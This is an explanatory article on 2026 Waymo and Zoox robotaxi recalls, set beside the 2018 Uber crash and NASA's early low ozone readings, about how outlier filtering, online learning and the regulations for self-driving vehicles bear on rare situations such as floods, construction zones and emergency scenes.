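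On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Transport Topics, a trade newspaper, reported that this happened in San Antonio. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the vehicle detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its vehicles away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report, and NHTSA replied in May that the company would have to describe it in an amended report.

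The second recall followed several incidents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In Phoenix, Waymo vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to improve how its vehicles responded to closures. On May 18, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, decided on a recall on June 8 and began installing new software on June 16. The software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards and slows the vehicle when it may be in one.

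Zoox recalled its 105 vehicles after a single event. On June 20, an empty vehicle drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene not marked off with cones. It braked hard, tried to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox decided on the recall on July 7 and then, as an interim measure, did more to avoid active fires. The original version of the report, which NHTSA received on July 8, already mentions this measure, so Zoox must have introduced it within about a day of the decision. It released new software on July 15.

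The table includes two more Waymo recalls from November. It shows the number of days from the first event listed to the start of the software release.

| Recall | Vehicles | Events listed | Interim restriction | Software remedy | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, flooded roads | 3,791 | April 20 | April 20 | In development at filing | – |
| Waymo, construction zones | 3,871 | April 11 and 19, May 18 | After the April events, and again on May 19 | June 16 to 29 | 66 |
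| Zoox, heavy smoke | 105 | June 20 | July 7 or 8 | July 15 | 25 |
| Waymo, manually directed traffic | 4,488 | May 8 | None reported | Mid-September to November 6 | About 130 |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | October 1 to November 9 | From November 6 | In development at filing | – |

A restriction can take effect quickly because nobody has to work out how the vehicle should handle the situation. Within hours, Waymo could keep its vehicles off roads that might flood, whereas teaching them when to stop for water takes development and testing. The restriction also protects vehicles that have never encountered a flood. An online update in the San Antonio vehicle would have changed only that vehicle, unless Waymo had copied the new parameters to the others.

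Both companies investigated centrally and then changed the software across their whole fleets. Their filings don't describe any vehicle learning from its own encounter. The companies also don't explain how they changed the software, so the remedies could include retrained models, new rules or both.

### Failures that continued after a fix

By June 29, every Waymo vehicle capable of driverless operation had the construction-zone software. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo vehicles then entered closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6, and three more times on November 9. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

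The interim measures didn't work at first. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper article that draws on the recall filing, reports that on November 6 Waymo narrowed where its vehicles could drive, but the last three events happened three days later. Waymo added restrictions on November 10 and 11. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred its driverless vehicles from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway service across the country on November 18 and filed the recall the next day, without a software remedy.

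The November cases show that a fix for known construction zones may not cover every kind of lane closure. In one of them, a vehicle tried to pass a police car that was weaving across the lanes to slow traffic. The reports give no freeway mileage, so the June software could still have reduced the rate of such events even though new ones occurred.

A software fix for how Waymo vehicles behave around school buses is similarly in doubt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes vehicles that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo installed the fix in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, most of the violations NHTSA was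 examining happened after Waymo had reported the fix as complete.

Besides keeping a recording of a rare failure, a developer therefore has to find out which other situations would cause it and recreate enough of them in closed-loop tests before release. If the tests contain only the original scene, a model can pass them and still fail on a variation of it.

### Vehicles that stopped correctly and then moved off

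The second November recall involved software that could lose track of an instruction within a single encounter. On May 8, a Waymo vehicle reached an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. It recognised the signal to stop and stopped. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from view, the intersection appeared clear, and the vehicle moved off. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that it hit a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo found that its software didn't reliably keep following an instruction while the person who gave it was out of sight. The company identified no other collision with this cause.

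Zoox reported a related problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). A vehicle that was stopped or moving at less than half a metre a second could drive on without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it.

In both failures, the system had information and then lost it while driving. More examples in the training data might have helped, but so might a simple rule that an instruction to stop remains valid until someone cancels it. An outlier filter for online updates wouldn't cause the system to lose the information about the officer at the intersection, because the filter affects what the model learns from the event afterwards.

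### What the filings leave open

Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in its reports on the flood and construction-zone recalls, as did Zoox in its report on the smoke recall. The companies' descriptions of the defects point to several kinds of failure. In the flood, the vehicle detected the water but responded badly. In the construction zones, Waymo says the software may have either failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Only a failure to recognise something points fairly directly to missing training examples, and those examples could be missing because nobody had ever recorded them.

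Zoox's case probably involved a missing capability. In Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*, the company says the update adds the ability to detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations. Zoox may have had too little data on smoke, never labelled it, or not designed the system to look for it. A filter that discarded smoky images as bad data would have had the same result, but the filing contains no evidence of one.

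Some of these events might not have looked like outliers to an online motion model. A vehicle that drives smoothly between two cones into a closed lane can end up where its model predicted, with very little prediction error. A filter that skips large errors would accept the data from those moments, and a fleet search for large errors would miss them. To find them, the company would need another signal, such as a report from the road authority, a call from the police or a map of planned closures.

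The number of events is also a poor guide to how common a situation is. Seven Waymo vehicles entered the Bay Area construction lanes on one day, and five drove past the Phoenix closure signs on another. Vehicles with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place, so these were probably not twelve independent failures. A developer who split recordings from one night between training and test data could get a very misleading test result, because the model would have been trained on almost the same scene.

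Zoox found no other event like the one on June 20, and a single event gives only a very rough estimate of a rate. If such events occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for their average number over the same amount of driving is 0.03 to 5.6. Waymo's fleet is about 37 times as large. If each vehicle drove as much and in similar places, a fleet of that size would have between about 1 and 200 such events, so a situation that a small operator has met only once could be routine for a larger one.

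### When is an emergency scene an outlier?

In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers of automated vehicles about emergency scenes. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* reports that NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison saw "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to recognise signs such as smoke and flares. He demanded that companies fix the problem by the end of the month. NHTSA objected to treating these scenes as rare edge cases.

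A scene that is rare in one vehicle's data can be common across a city. Suppose a vehicle meets an active emergency scene once every 20,000 miles and takes 30 seconds to pass it. At the average US driving speed of 30.9 mph, such scenes make up about 1/78,000 of the vehicle's driving time. A filter that skips one moment in a thousand could therefore skip all of them. But a fleet of 3,800 vehicles, each driving 150 miles a day, would meet about 28 such scenes every day. The mileage figures are hypothetical, but they show why a developer shouldn't use a single vehicle's experience to decide what is too unusual to matter.

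Whether an event is unusual also depends on who is judging. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by his first rolling roadblock, a manoeuvre familiar to California drivers in which police slow freeway traffic. He stayed behind the police car anyway, because he knew enough about police cars in general to know what to do.

If a developer collected training data mostly on clear roads, smoke will be an outlier in that data. Its outlier status doesn't show how often drivers meet smoke or how much harm a mistake would do. NHTSA's objection supports a separate list of situations that a model must handle, with enough examples and tests for each, no matter how rarely it appears in the driving record.

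### The Uber crash of 2018

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the system discarded information and delayed braking by design. People sometimes cite the crash as an example of software that filtered out an unusual person, but both design choices concerned how the system behaved while driving, not which data to exclude from model updates.

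The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then changed its classification several times.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Changed to "unknown" and planned a path around her |
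| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the vehicle's path, and began a one-second delay before braking |
| 0.2 | Ended the delay, sounded a warning and began to slow down |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Suppose a pedestrian crosses the road at 1.4 metres a second. After tracking her for a second, the software can predict that she will be 3.5 metres further across in 2.5 seconds. If it discards her earlier positions and has only her latest one, it cannot calculate her speed and may predict that she will stay where she is.

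Uber added the braking delay because the system sometimes identified dangers that weren't there. The software held back hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. At about 43 mph, the vehicle travelled some 19 metres in that second. If braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software left full-strength braking to the safety operator, who was looking at a phone. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety management among the contributing factors.

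Uber was balancing false alarms against real dangers, the same trade-off involved in filtering outliers. But its one-second delay postponed the response to a current observation, whereas a training filter determines whether that observation will change the model. Removing every such filter from Uber's training process would not have removed the delay. The NTSB also found that the system's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so the problem went well beyond how the software treated noisy detections.

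### The low ozone readings

The other familiar example is the Antarctic ozone hole. According to NASA's own record, its software flagged satellite readings of very low ozone as suspect but kept them. In the popular version, the software assumed the readings were errors and threw them away, so NASA missed the hole until British scientists discovered it from the ground.

The readings came from an instrument on NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite, launched in 1978. The processing software flagged any value below 180 Dobson units, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 1.8 millimetres thick at the Earth's surface, because scientists had not expected lower values. According to Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, who worked on the data at NASA, the team noticed in 1984 that many of the flagged readings from October 1983 were clustered over Antarctica. Random instrument errors would have been unlikely to cluster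 this way.

The team then looked for a second measurement. The ground station at the South Pole had reported about 300 units, which suggested the satellite was wrong, but the station's figures turned out to be incorrect. Bhartia submitted a summary of the satellite results for a conference in August 1985. Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published their discovery in May of that year, using measurements from their own ground stations. NASA's stored readings then showed how large the hole was and how it had developed since the late 1970s.

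This is a good example of quarantine. NASA had kept the flagged readings, so its scientists could go back to them, and a threshold set too high only delayed the discovery. The delay still mattered, and it would have been longer if nobody had looked at the flags. The case also shows that a second signal, like the one in the million-moment example, can itself be wrong.

An online learner leaves less time to re-examine rejected data than NASA had. If a vehicle rejects an observation and then overwrites the recording, nobody can later notice that hundreds of rejected observations came from the same icy bridge. Grouping rejected data by place, weather and sensor to look for such patterns would take little effort, if the fleet operator keeps enough information about each rejection.

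### What laws and standards require

The main rules differ in how they treat a system that changes in use. The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Rule | Status | Position on updates in the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since 2024, but reaches approved vehicles mainly through later vehicle rules | Allows continued learning, with safeguards |
| US crash-reporting order | In force since 2021, with looser requirements since June 2025 | None |
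| UN Regulations 156 and 157 | In force since 2021 in countries that apply them | Favour identifiable, approved versions |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification, published in December 2024 | Favours controlled releases |

The EU AI Act deals with continued learning most directly. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect its later inputs. For example, a driving model that brakes too often could make the drivers behind it brake and then learn that frequent braking is normal. The article also requires suitable measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

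Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training data to be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A filter can reduce errors but make the data less representative, so a developer who follows Article 10 has reason to check what it removes. The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically.

These duties don't apply directly to cars, however. The Act leaves vehicles that need type approval to the EU's vehicle legislation, and requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under that legislation. The Act sets no deadline for this. It also allows a high-risk system to keep learning without a new assessment if the developer specified the changes in advance and the first assessment covered them. This provision resembles the fixed limits that openpilot places on its steering estimates, but the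 Commission doesn't have to consider it for vehicles.

In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. They must report the most serious crashes within five days. The order doesn't cover near-collisions, so it wouldn't have required Waymo to report its eleven closed-lane events, none of which involved a collision. Those events became public through the recall and California's action. Zoox had to report its smoke event as a condition of the exemption programme that allows its vehicles on the road.

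US rules favor neither online updates nor tested releases, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA acts if a defect appears. But online updates could make a recall much harder to define. Waymo identified the affected vehicles by their software. If each vehicle had learned different parameters, two vehicles with the same software could behave differently, and the company would need each vehicle's parameter history to find which had the defect.

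The UN system favours tested releases more clearly. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the vehicle to record events such as a switch to automated driving, an emergency manoeuvre or a detected collision, and the software version in use must be identifiable for each. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to manage software updates and check whether an update affects the vehicle's approval. Both are written for software that has versions. Even if the approval covered a model that learns within set limits, the recorded version number wouldn't show what the model had learned by the time of a crash.

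Neither regulation requires the vehicle to store the camera or radar data that a developer would need to retrain a model. The UN working party has also drafted a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which it put forward for adoption in 2026. The draft relies on audits of the manufacturer's safety management, a documented safety case, tests, and monitoring of vehicles in service. The United States doesn't use the UN's approval system, so these regulations don't apply to Waymo or Zoox on American roads.

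ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary, but it comes closest to addressing the data that a filter leaves out. It treats datasets as part of the safety work, so developers have to specify what the data should cover and look for gaps. Developers therefore have good reason to examine rejected observations before each controlled release, but neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor the other rules specifically require them to keep every observation that an online learner rejects.
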